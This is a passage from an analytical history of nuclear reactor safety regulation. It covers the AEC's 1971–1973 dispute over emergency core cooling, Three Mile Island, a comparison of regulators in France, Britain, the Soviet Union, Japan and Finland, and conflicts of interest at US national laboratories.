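In the late 1960s the reactor companies thought that much of the AEC's safety research was a waste of money. Walker describes a 1967 letter in which Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on the subject, complained that the research had not significantly helped the industry or the regulatory staff and that it focused on very unlikely accidents. At a meeting in February 1968, vendors told the regulators that they already had enough information for their current designs.

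The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) disagreed. Its executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, pointed out that nobody had tested a reactor's safety systems under the conditions of a major accident, so it was hard to say how much margin they had, if any. The regulatory staff thought the designs were basically sound but wanted evidence.

They had little power to get it, because another part of the AEC, the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, controlled the research budget. The division was run by the engineer Milton Shaw, and its priority was the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes. According to Walker, annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. By the beginning of 1970, the first LOFT tests with a nuclear core had slipped from 1971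 to late 1974, and they eventually slipped to 1978.

The AEC asked the vendors to pay for more of the work. The vendors were already spending considerable sums on their own safety systems and mostly declined. An ACRS staff member left one meeting with the impression that the vendors thought whoever had raised the safety questions should pay to answer them. Meanwhile, the government's budget office asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was licensing reactors it had judged to be safe. The question was fair, and the AEC could have answered it better if it had delayed some of the licences until the research was done.

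### Two sets of bad results

In November and December 1970 the contractor Idaho Nuclear ran the four Semiscale tests in which about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break. The rig was crude, but the computer codes had not predicted the result, and reactor vendors used similar methods to show that real plants were safe. One scientist who worked on the tests said he and his colleagues felt fairly sure they could flood a real core, but couldn't quantify the margin of safety.

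Researchers at Oak Ridge had meanwhile been heating fuel tubes to find out how they fail. Hot tubes swell from the pressure of the gas inside them, which narrows the channels that the emergency water flows through. In commercial cores of the time, the gap between neighbouring tubes was only about a third of a tube's width, so tubes that swelled by more than that at the same height would touch. The industry's experiments had indicated that swelling would not exceed 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge found that it might exceed 100 per cent.

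The Oak Ridge researchers also disagreed with the vendors about when the tubes become brittle. Steam reacts with the hot metal and makes it brittle, so the tubes can shatter and let the fuel collapse into a heap that water can't get through. The vendors claimed that tubes would hold up as long as they stayed below 2,700 °F (1,482 °C). At Oak Ridge, tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F (1,371 °C), or after 35 minutes at 1,950 °F (1,066 °C). The time at high temperature mattered as well as the peak, so tubes could become brittle even if they stayed below a single temperature limit.

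So far this favours the state-origin argument, since two government laboratories had produced evidence that contradicted the vendors. But the regulators weren't ready for this evidence. In March 1971 Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the ACRS that his staff were unsure they could vouch for the emergency cooling at several plants awaiting permits or licences. He asked a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering, to report within a month.

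Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. The Idaho team had also taken the Semiscale rig apart to build a better one, so nobody could repeat the tests. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Hanauer asked. The AEC tried to keep the results to itself and did not even tell the Joint Committee until two of its members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

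### Whose calculations the AEC relied on

The next day, an ACRS subcommittee met at O'Hare airport in Chicago with the regulatory staff and Shaw's division. The minutes, ACRS's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971), show that some of the regulators had little trust in the codes. Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that analysed how safety systems perform, said the codes could not predict what would happen if one of the large inlet pipes broke. He added that several people who knew the codes well thought the results could not be believed. When a committee member asked whether he expected a catastrophic accident by 1974, he said no, though he thought reactors' safety history had not been good.

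On 1 June, Rosen and his deputy, Robert Colmar, sent the task force their objections to the rules it was drafting. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a detailed account that sympathises with the AEC's critics, quotes their memo, which describes the draft as a "prescription" for the AEC to apply to each vendor's codes and then use as a basis for licensing. Rosen and Colmar thought this would make sense only if the codes were finished products, and they believed the codes were too uncertain to use for licensing.

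Under the arrangement they described, the AEC would specify some of the assumptions, but the vendor would supply the program, run it and report the answer. Hanauer's group examined the programs with Idaho Nuclear's help rather than simply taking the vendors' word. Most of the group's members concluded that the designs were conservative, but others thought the programs were unproven on important points.

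The AEC did not wait for them to agree. It announced "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling on 19 June 1971 and formally published them ten days later. The calculated temperature of the fuel tubes had to stay below 2,300 °F (1,260 °C), no more than 1 per cent of the metal could react with water or steam, and the core had to cool before the tubes became brittle. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, and President Nixon had just sent Congress an energy programme that depended on public confidence in reactors.

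The interim criteria did make some requirements stricter, however. Because of Semiscale, vendors had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was emptying, a quarter to a third of the total, would be lost. A few plants had to plan for lower power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and 2 per cent at Indian Point 2, near New York City. Within about seven months, a public experiment had changed what vendors were allowed to assume. But the vendors still did the calculations, and their representatives did not consider the new rules unreasonable.

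### Regulators cut off from their own laboratories

That same month the AEC stopped paying for the Oak Ridge experiments on fuel tubes. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at the laboratory, wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded". He said no one really knew what would happen in a core after a loss of coolant. In December he sent AEC headquarters a long letter explaining why the laboratory was not certain that the interim criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of his superiors then phoned headquarters to ask for it back, saying it was only a draft, though Cottrell later testified that it was not.

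The official channels between the regulatory staff and the laboratory barely worked, though the staff might have been expected to take the laboratory's side, or at least to know its views in detail. By May 1971, according to the ACRS minutes, a steering committee meant to coordinate Shaw's division with the regulators had not met for a year. Andrew Pressesky, Shaw's deputy for safety, said at the ACRS meeting that less than $1 million a year went directly to supporting the regulatory staff. Hanauer said he had recently needed to redirect $100,000 to urgent safety research, and that Shaw's division had not been fully cooperative, although it found the money once the need became obvious.

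Shaw's office also reviewed the laboratories' reports before publication. Curtis Haire managed safety research for Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that had taken over the work in Idaho. He testified in 1972 that his staff had to cut nearly all discussion of what the Semiscale failures might mean for real emergency cooling systems. Asked whether this was censorship, Shaw more or less accepted the word but said that reports should contain facts rather than speculation. Haire thought the division wanted to avoid answering questions from the public.

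A more serious charge is that Shaw's division forbade safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly. *Seventies*, an undated history of reactor safety, attributes this allegation to articles in *Science* magazine. Any such ban was not complete, since Idaho Nuclear was helping Hanauer's task force. Still, Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, complained to the AEC's chairman that the national laboratories had not been closely involved in writing the interim criteria, as he thought they should have been. The regulators wrote their most important safety rule without much help from the laboratories, even though they worked for the agency that owned them.

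### What the laboratory experts said in public

Outsiders had less trouble getting the laboratories' views. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, had begun to oppose the licensing of a reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. In November 1971 three of its members visited Oak Ridge: Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, and the physicists Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie. To their surprise, the Oak Ridge scientists largely agreed with them.

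Kendall had used the laboratory's data to estimate that about 85 per cent of the fuel tubes could swell enough to block 70 to 100 per cent of a cooling channel. Donald Trauger, an associate director of Oak Ridge, reported to Shaw that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

The AEC opened a national rulemaking on 30 November 1971 to stop the same argument from recurring in successive licensing cases, and hearings began in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, all four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The AEC refused to let the citizens' groups subpoena documents or witnesses.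 It released most of the internal memos they wanted after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and they received others by post in unmarked envelopes.

The hearings took 135 days, spread over a year and a half, and the AEC's own people gave some of the most damaging evidence:

- Colmar testified that he had become aware of problems with emergency cooling in February 1970, nine months before the Semiscale failures, while correcting Westinghouse's misinterpretation of its own computer programs. He called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and favoured running reactors at reduced power until better experiments were available.
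- Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, said that lowering one variable in the codes by 20 per cent could turn an acceptable result into a melted core. Other witnesses put an error of that size within the uncertainty of the measurements. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben's conclusion, but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood that area better than he did.
- Philip Rittenhouse, who had led the cancelled work on fuel tubes at Oak Ridge, said that many colleagues shared his doubts. When a lawyer challenged him to back this up, he read out a list of 28 names.

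Speaking up may have hurt people's careers. In January 1972 the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his job running the safety programme after he testified, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

The dissenters did not all want the same thing, and doubting that a calculation proves a reactor safe is different from believing the reactor is unsafe. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others petitioned the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, the AEC replied that none of the experts they cited supported such drastic action. The agency was defending itself, and Colmar at least had favoured some reduction in power. But the AEC was right that many of the experts were complaining about missing evidence rather than predicting that emergency cooling would fail.

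### The final rule, and who turned out to be right

Three of the four manufacturers wanted the AEC to weaken the interim criteria, and the fourth, General Electric, was willing to keep them. Ford and Kendall argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors. The regulatory staff proposed rules somewhat stricter than the interim ones and speculated that some plants might have to cut their power by up to 20 per cent until they upgraded their cooling systems. On 28 December 1973 the commissioners essentially adopted the staff's proposal.

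Westinghouse's AP600 later had to meet this rule. The rule lowered the temperature limit by 100 °F and added the limit on how much of a tube's thickness could oxidise. Both limits rested largely on tests in which Oak Ridge researchers crushed rings of oxidised tubing to see when they would crack. So Oak Ridge, which the AEC had largely left out in 1971, supplied much of the evidence for the rule the AEC adopted in 1973.

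Kendall called the changes mostly cosmetic, because the AEC still did not know enough to be sure that emergency cooling would work. In the autumn of 1972, before the hearings had finished, the AEC had told its local licensing boards to disregard the emergency cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants.

A federal appeals court rejected Nader's challenge in May 1975. Robinson (1975), in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety rather than a guarantee, and noted that the final rule kept three of the four interim criteria with changes of wording. The ruling is little evidence of whether the codes were any good, because the court considered only whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, and Nader's side had not taken part in the rulemaking.

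The LOFT results eventually suggested that the vendors had been closer to the truth about the engineering than their critics. Walker also says the questions about emergency cooling turned out to be resolvable with time and money. But nobody could have known this in 1971. Neither the vendors' confidence nor the AEC's licensing of their plants had been based on a realistic test.

### Three Mile Island and the new regulator

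Congress blamed all of this partly on the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator, and created the NRC partly for that reason. The NRC had no reactors to promote and had its own research office, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is a harder test for the argument that regulators' expertise came from the state.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its staff found that the NRC relied heavily on utilities and vendors to monitor themselves. Inspectors often lacked first-hand information about a plant, so they worked from the utility's records. The NRC also collected reports of equipment failures and mishaps from every plant in the country, but had no system for finding patterns across them.

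One of those mishaps closely resembled the accident. About eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same vendor, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also misread the water level and cut back the emergency water. They avoided a similar accident because the reactor was running at very low power and they realised their mistake in time. *Seventies* recounts that Bert Dunn, a safety manager at Babcock & Wilcox, saw how dangerous this could have been and drafted a warning for the owners of all the company's plants, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

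Like the vendor, some people at the NRC understood the problem. In January 1978 an NRC official wrote that operators could be misled in just this way, but the agency did not pass the warning on to utilities. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had looked into the Davis-Besse incident, spent more than a year trying to get his superiors to take it seriously. He finally got a meeting with two commissioners about a week before the accident.

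The research office was poorly placed to help. The Kemeny commission found that the NRC's main offices worked largely on their own and exchanged little information, so licensing staff and inspectors did not necessarily learn from the agency's researchers. The research also reflected the earlier controversy. After the hearings of 1972 and 1973, much of the new effort went into LOFT and the large pipe break. The *Reactor Safety Study* had ranked small leaks as the greater risk in 1975, but they received much more attention only after one had destroyed a reactor. The commission recommended restructuring the NRC to concentrate it on safety.

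### Who has to prove that a reactor is safe

Sceptics can also point out that nuclear regulation puts the burden of proof on the applicant by design. At the O'Hare meeting in 1971, Pressesky said that it was up to applicants to support their own applications, and another participant thought that Westinghouse, rather than the AEC's research division, should bear the main burden of proof on emergency cooling. The rules under which Westinghouse later applied for the AP600 required the company to show, through analysis, tests, experience or some combination, that each new safety feature would work.

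So in practice the applicant still supplies most of the test data. NuScale, an American company whose small reactor design the NRC certified in 2023, ran its own scaled-down test facility at Oregon State University and commissioned further experiments from SIET, the Italian company that had tested the AP600. The NRC can watch such tests, question the results and repeat some of the calculations, but reproducing all the tests would be very expensive.

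There are good reasons for this arrangement. The company that will profit from a reactor pays for most of the evidence, and the regulator can spend its smaller budget on whatever looks doubtful. But the company also chooses most of the tests, and it may not look very hard for problems that nobody has asked about.

The burden of proof protects the public only if the regulator is willing to refuse licences. Hanauer said bluntly at O'Hare that one way to make vendors respond to the emergency cooling problem was not to issue licences. He also said he didn't know how the AEC could tell companies that research was necessary if they didn't need it to get a licence. If a regulator approves plants without the evidence, the burden in effect moves to whoever wants to stop them. In 1972, Ford and Kendall were trying to meet it with a few volunteers and a borrowed stack of government reports.

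### Expertise that existed but went unused

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that the dispute over emergency cooling became public only because there were publicly funded experts. Government contractors ran the Semiscale tests, and government laboratories employed most of the people who contradicted AEC policy under oath. If all the experiments had belonged to vendors, Kendall would have had no independent data to analyse. He told the hearing that the Oak Ridge engineers knew far more about emergency cooling than he did, and that the difficulty was "that they are not heard".

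This reply rebuts the claim that nuclear regulators had only industry to turn to. It is weaker against the claim that they depended on industry in practice. The AEC could easily have consulted the experts in the spring of 1971, but they got a hearing only through leaked documents, a threatened lawsuit and the efforts of a determined group of outsiders.

In the emergency cooling dispute, the regulator's most basic shortage was data. Nobody had measured what happens when a large pipe breaks in a realistic reactor, so questioning Westinghouse could not have produced the answer. The AEC owned facilities where it could have run the experiment, but its regulatory staff had poor access to them because they could not decide what was tested there or keep the researchers employed. Rosen, Colmar and Lauben on the staff had the judgement to see the weaknesses of the vendors' codes, as did the people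 at Oak Ridge, but the officials who wrote the interim criteria overruled or bypassed them.

The NRC had a different problem before Three Mile Island. It had access to reports of the Davis-Besse incident, and its inspectors could visit the plant, although their dependence on utilities' records weakened that access. A few of its employees also saw what the incident meant. The NRC's judgement failed at the level of the organisation, because nobody had the job of recognising a warning like Creswell's and making sure every control room received it.

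## Whether a regulator needs a home-grown technology: evidence from other countries

If American regulators owed their expertise to a government that had invented the technology, then countries that bought their reactors abroad should have weaker regulators than countries that developed their own. Comparing France, Britain, the Soviet Union, Japan and Finland gives a rough test of this. The relevant evidence for each country includes who did the safety calculations, who paid for them, and whether the regulator's own analysis ever led it to refuse a company's request.

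"Home-grown" can mean that a country designed the reactors it runs, or that its government did a lot of nuclear research while companies built foreign designs. France and Japan fit the second description for most of their plants.

Many regulators outside the United States get their analysis from a technical support organisation, which supplies research, testing and scientific advice. West and colleagues note that these organisations may work for power plants as well as regulators, whereas the NRC's research office does no commercial work.

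### France: a safety institute that left the atomic energy commission

The French government founded its atomic energy commission, the CEA, in 1945. The CEA and the state-owned utility EDF first built gas-cooled reactors to French designs. In 1969 the government switched to pressurised-water reactors, which Framatome built under licence from Westinghouse. French safety experts therefore had to master an American design, though the CEA already knew pressurised-water reactors from its work on submarines.

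In 1976 the CEA grouped its safety specialists in an institute called IPSN. By then it also owned about 30 per cent of Framatome, so the people who checked the vendor's work were employed by one of its shareholders. The institute could still produce results that were awkward for the industry, even in research that EDF helped pay for. In 1993 IPSN researchers used a CEA test reactor at Cadarache to send a burst of power through fuel that had already spent years in a power station. The metal tube around the fuel failed at about 30 calories per gram, when the American limit for such accidents, based mostly on tests of fresher fuel, was still 280. Specialists argued about whether the test was typical, but it helped persuade regulators in several countries to look again at old fuel.

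The institute left the CEA under a 2001 law and became IRSN, a public body answerable to several ministries. The regulator, ASN, became independent of the government in 2006. *Compte rendu n° 172* (2023), the record of a meeting of the French parliament's office for science and technology (OPECST), describes how ASN wrote the rules and granted permissions, drawing on its own staff and on IRSN's experts. IRSN delivered 399 pieces of work to ASN in 2024, including 179 formal expert opinions (ASNR, 2025). The state paid for most of this, with a levy on nuclear operators.

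ASN did overrule EDF. At Flamanville 3, a new reactor in Normandy, EDF had promised to build the main steam pipes so well that it would not need to analyse what would happen if one broke. Some of the welds fell short of that standard, and eight of them were hard to reach because they lay where the pipes pass through the double wall of the reactor building. EDF argued that it could safely leave those eight as they were. Specialists from ASN and IRSN and a panel of outside experts reviewed the argument, and in June 2019 ASN told EDF to repair the welds before starting the reactor. EDF then raised its estimate of the plant's cost by €1.5 billion.

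EDF had supplied the facts about the welds, as it usually does. ASN says that EDF found the first signs of corrosion cracks in safety pipes at Civaux in 2021 through its own ultrasonic inspections, and reported them to the regulator. EDF and the vendor Areva also told ASN about tests pointing to weak steel in the lid of Flamanville's reactor vessel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. ASN concluded from the results that quality control during manufacture had been deficient. French regulators were well able to make their own judgements, but they depended on the companies for data about particular plants.

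### The French merger

In February 2023 the French government proposed merging IRSN into ASN. It dropped the plan during a tense period in parliament, and OPECST revived it that July. A law of May 2024 created the merged regulator, ASNR, which began work on 1 January 2025 (ASNR, 2025).

OPECST's case was partly about workload. France planned a series of new EDF reactors while keeping its old ones running, and start-ups were proposing small reactors, so the regulator would soon have to deal with many more companies. OPECST's two rapporteurs, Jean-Luc Fugit and Stéphane Piednoir, also argued that expert assessment and decision were less separate in practice than on paper. At the Chinon power station, they found ASN and IRSN staff working together as project teams, and almost everyone they interviewed described assessment and decision as a continuum. The rapporteurs wanted one crisis centre,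 more staff, and pay that could compete with the industry's.

Opponents, including the CGT, a trade union federation, argued that whoever assesses a risk must be free of the decision-maker's control and constraints. The CGT added that an autonomous institute can argue openly with the regulator, the operator and the public. In a scholarly article on public participation, Lorino asks whether the reform puts cost and speed ahead of safety. The bill's full title did little to ease these worries, since it gave the purpose of the reorganisation as meeting the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry, according to *Avis n° 17 sur le projet de loi* (2023), an opinion from HCTISN, the national committee on nuclear transparency.

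Parliament added some protection by requiring ASNR to write rules separating expert assessment from decision and to present them to OPECST. By OPECST's account, the government was more than reluctant, and the National Assembly deleted the requirement before a joint committee of both houses restored it. OPECST had also recommended that ASNR publish its expert reports separately from the decisions based on them, but at the same time. Publishing this way lets outsiders see when the regulator has gone against its own experts, but they can't use the experts' findings before the decision, as Kendall was able to do with Oak Ridge's data in 1971.

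It is too early to tell whether French expertise has become less independent, but money is already a problem. ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told parliament in 2026 that the government planned to cut the authority's non-salary budget by a quarter over three years, about €30 million out of €135 million. He said the cuts would fall on research. Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire* reports that opponents of nuclear expansion defended the regulator's budget most vigorously.

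ASNR has nevertheless continued to build. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it opened a facility at Cadarache to test safety systems that work without pumps, like those of the AP600, so that it can assess new designs independently. But it can't do everything itself, and La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) describes its search for an outside firm to check EDF's environmental study for two new reactors.

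### Britain and the Soviet Union: two states that designed their own reactors

Britain is closer to the American pattern. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body founded in 1954, developed gas-cooled reactors, first to make plutonium for weapons and then to generate electricity. After a fire in a plutonium reactor at Windscale in 1957, Parliament passed a licensing law, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to enforce it. The Authority's sites were exempt from licensing until 1990.

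The inspectorate never had anything like the Idaho test site. Companies did the safety calculations, and inspectors questioned them. The inspectorate hired contractors to check the parts it doubted. The companies paid for most of this through charges. For deeper research, Britain long relied on the Authority, which had expertise but was hardly neutral.

The Authority's part in the dispute over pressurised-water reactors shows both sides of this. In 1974 Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist who had been the government's chief scientific adviser, warned that small cracks might grow and burst the reactor vessel. A study group under the Authority's Walter Marshall examined the question for years and concluded that the vessels could be safe if their makers inspected them very thoroughly. The Authority then ran a centre that tested inspectors on steel blocks containing deliberate flaws. This was valuable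 public expertise about an imported design. But Marshall strongly supported the pressurised-water reactor, and in 1982 he became chairman of the utility that wanted to build one at Sizewell.

British regulators have also made vendors change their designs. In 2009 the inspectorate objected that the EPR, the French design used at Flamanville, relied too much on linked computer systems, so that one fault might disable both the normal controls and the safety systems. EDF and Areva added a non-computerised backup to the British version. The inspectors had reached their conclusion by examining the design, long after Britain had stopped developing its own reactors. By then the government had also sold the Authority's commercial arm, which had taken over much of its safety consultancy.

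Having a unique technology can even make independence harder. No other country runs a fleet like Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, whose graphite cores crack with age. The British regulator couldn't use another country's analysis of the cracking, so it paid for a graphite research group at the University of Manchester.

The Soviet Union had more state expertise than Britain and much less independent regulation. Its government invented, designed, built and ran its own reactors. In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that pushing the control rods in could briefly raise the power at the bottom of the core. The state's own designers knew about this fault, but nobody had corrected it by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. The country had set up a nuclear safety inspectorate in 1983, but it had little authority over the ministries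 that built and ran the plants.

### Japan: a strong institute and a weak regulator

According to MDWiki's *Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute*, the institute (JAERI) dates to June 1956, and some early Japanese researchers had studied at Argonne in the United States. Japanese utilities bought their first commercial reactors from Britain and America, and Japanese manufacturers then built American designs under licence. JAERI meanwhile became very good at safety research. It built ROSA, the rig the NRC used to test the AP600. A few months after the French result of 1993, JAERI also saw used fuel fail early, at about 60 calories per gram.

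Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, handled licensing. From 2003 NISA had a technical support organisation, JNES, which repeated some of the utilities' calculations at public expense. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work. So Japan already had a large public laboratory, a body that did confirmatory analysis, and two layers of review when the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

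The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident called it man-made. It concluded in July 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators, partly because the utilities knew so much more than the officials who supervised them. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations of the accident and finds that they mostly agreed that oversight had been weak, even though the people who set up each one distrusted the others.

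For example, a 1977 Japanese guide required plants to survive about 30 minutes without any outside or emergency power. The United States began requiring longer periods in 1988. Japanese officials reconsidered their rule, but decided that the country's power supply was very reliable and let utilities choose whether to prepare for longer blackouts, according to Morimoto and Sawada's *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2021), a commentary first published in Japanese a few months after the Fukushima accident. Documents released in 2012 showed that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission's staff had asked Tokyo Electric, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, to explain in writing why 30 minutes was enough. Morimoto and Sawada accept that a stricter rule might not have prevented the accident, but think it would have left the operators better prepared.

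The state also had relevant knowledge about tsunamis. In 2002 government earthquake researchers said that a very large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. Tokyo Electric applied that finding to Fukushima Daiichi in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for about 6 metres. The company gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA could have commissioned the calculation from someone else years earlier.

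Morimoto and Sawada put much of the blame on how Japan staffed NISA. The agency had six directors general between January 2001 and August 2011, each serving about two years. The head of Finland's regulator could stay until age 67, and heads of Sweden's regulator served seven years on average. To make up for NISA's weak expertise, the government appointed university professors to advisory committees and accepted their recommendations. Morimoto and Sawada wanted more full-time specialists and fewer transfers from other ministries.

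In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which does not answer to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The NRA absorbed JNES in 2014, a decade before a similar merger in France. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) lists remaining problems: pressure from a pro-nuclear government, the lack of any independent body to evaluate the NRA, and evacuation plans that are not part of licensing. But in November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its owner could not rule out an active fault underneath it, the kind of decision NISA had been notably slow to make. An expert panel convened by the NRA had already concluded in 2013 that the fault was probably active.

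### Finland: bought reactors, built expertise

Finland has never designed a power reactor. The *Finnish report on nuclear safety* (2022), by the country's regulator, STUK, lists two Soviet pressurised-water reactors at Loviisa, and two boiling-water reactors and a French EPR at Olkiluoto. The boiling-water reactors came from Sweden.

From the start, Finland set stricter safety requirements for its Loviisa reactors than the Soviet Union, which had designed them. Soviet reactors of this type did not have the strong containment building that Western plants used to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The Finnish side insisted on one, along with Western control equipment.

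VTT, a state-owned research centre, does much of STUK's analysis, performing safety calculations and supplying tools for them. It also ran the country's only research reactor until 2015. In 1990 VTT and the university at Lappeenranta completed an electrically heated test rig that reproduced a Loviisa reactor at full height and 1/305 of its volume. The rig was much cheaper than LOFT, and American laboratories had little reason to study that type of reactor themselves.

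The nuclear companies pay for most of this. Regulation cost 38.8 million Finnish marks in 2000, and STUK charged 31.1 million of that, about 80 per cent, to the users of nuclear energy (Tossavainen, 2001, *Regulatory control of nuclear safety in Finland*). The companies also pay into a fund for national safety research. The fees are compulsory, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding.

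VTT's independence is less secure. It advertises itself as a key support organisation for STUK, but it also offers licensing help to companies building nuclear plants. STUK's *Views on the Finnish nuclear regulatory guides* recounts that STUK asked VTT for an "independent review" of its rules in 2000. In a country with few nuclear specialists, it may be hard to find anyone who hasn't worked for both the regulator and the industry.

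The EPR was the main test of whether STUK could stand up to a vendor. Greenpeace International's *Review of the Finnish Radiation & Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) Assessment* (2005) questioned whether the preliminary safety report had given STUK enough grounds to recommend a construction licence. But STUK later refused to accept the design of the control systems, for much the same reason as the British inspectorate. In December 2008 its director, Jukka Laaksonen, wrote to the head of Areva that he saw no real progress, and complained about the attitude or lack of knowledge of some of the company's representatives. In November 2009 the Finnish, British and French regulators jointly told the designers to improve the systems' independence.

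Areva changed the design. World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* (2010) reports that STUK accepted the changes in June 2010 but demanded clearer proof that the systems were independent of each other. STUK's report for 2014, *Regulatory oversight of nuclear safety in Finland*, still calls the control systems the most important open issue in the design, although STUK approved their overall plan that year. The plant began regular operation in 2023, fourteen years late, for several reasons including the control systems. STUK found the weakness by examining the company's documents and did not need a calculation of its own. It is less clear how far STUK could have gone in a dispute like the one over emergency cooling, where nobody had the data.

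### What the comparison can show

| Country | Home-grown technology? | Independent capacity |
|---|---|---|
| France | Partly (state research, mostly American-derived reactors) | Strong |
| Britain | Yes, until the 1980s | Strong judgement, few facilities |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Weak |
| Japan, before 2012 | Partly (state research, mostly American-derived reactors) | Weak |
| Japan, since 2012 | As before | Stronger |
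| Finland | No | Strong for its size |

State origin isn't sufficient, because the Soviet state developed its own nuclear technology and still lacked an independent regulator. The AEC's treatment of its own laboratories in 1971 suggests the same. Japan is weaker evidence, because its reactors came from abroad, but it does show that a good public laboratory isn't enough.

Finland is the main evidence that a regulator can do without a home-grown technology. But Finland could draw on public knowledge that other governments, chiefly the American one, had spent decades creating. Along with Britain and Japan, it belonged to the consortium that paid for the later LOFT tests, and the NRC shares its safety codes with foreign organisations that contribute money or data in return. Finland's experience therefore doesn't show that regulators could have managed if every government had left reactor research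 to the vendors.

The ratings in the table are also rough. They depend heavily on known cases in which a regulator refused a company something, but a regulator that seldom refuses may be weak or may get what it wants in private. Hindsight also affects the ratings. Investigators went through NISA's files because a disaster had happened, and nobody has searched STUK's in the same way. Even if a home-grown technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong regulator, it could still make one more likely, and five countries are too few to rule that out.

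The countries also differ in other ways that could explain the results, such as how many utilities the regulator faces, whether it belongs to a ministry that promotes nuclear power, and how long its leaders stay. Leaders' attitudes may matter as well. In 1992, escaping steam at Sweden's Barsebäck plant tore off insulation, which partly blocked a strainer on the emergency cooling pumps. The Swedish regulator had missed this danger in its safety review, so its head asked the government to have an international team review the agency's competence. Morimoto and Sawada contrast this with NISA, which had a limited international review in 2007 and no follow-up.

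Comparing Japan before and after 2012 avoids some of these difficulties, because the reactors, the utilities and the state research institute stayed largely the same. The regulator's position in government, its control over its own technical staff, and the political consequences of approving a doubtful plant all changed. But they changed at about the same time, after an accident that had frightened the whole country, so it is hard to say which of them made the difference.

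## Whether US public experts have stayed independent of those who promote reactors

The NRC hires most of its outside experts from laboratories that belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), which also promotes nuclear power. The NRC's independence therefore depends partly on how the laboratories handle customers with conflicting interests. It also depends on whether the NRC has enough money and experienced staff to question what the laboratories, DOE and vendors tell it.

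### One group of experts, several customers

A reactor specialist at a national laboratory might help develop a new fuel for DOE, run a test for a vendor, and check another vendor's calculations for the NRC. In the mid-1980s the NRC was nearly as big a customer of the laboratories as DOE. According to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, DOE planned to spend about $118 million of its 1986 budget for civilian nuclear research at government organisations, and the NRC about $94 million, nearly all of it at the national laboratories. The electricity companies' research institute spent about $7 million at government organisations in 1985.

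To commission work, the NRC describes the task, the laboratory proposes a method and a price, and the NRC pays DOE for the contractor's time. A 1978 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to check for conflicts of interest before it signs a research contract, and to avoid or reduce any it finds. For example, if a laboratory has helped a vendor develop a method for predicting fuel temperatures, the NRC can ask a different laboratory to check the method, or insist on a team that had no part in the vendor's project. Federal contracting rules also require FFRDCs, the legal category that covers most of the laboratories, to be objective and free of such conflicts.

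These rules work best when the laboratory's other customer is a private company. They do little about conflicts involving DOE, which grades the contractor that runs the laboratory every year and decides whether to extend its contract. In 2005 Congress allowed the NRC to hire DOE or its laboratories even when a conflict couldn't be mitigated, as long as the NRC had an adequate justification. The NRC sometimes has little choice, because only one laboratory has the right test reactor or the few people who understand a particular fuel.

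Researchers can have a conflict of interest without distorting their results. In 1972, Oak Ridge researchers contradicted the AEC under oath while working at a laboratory it owned. But the AEC had already stopped paying for their experiments, and an owner can prevent unwelcome findings that way without censoring anyone.

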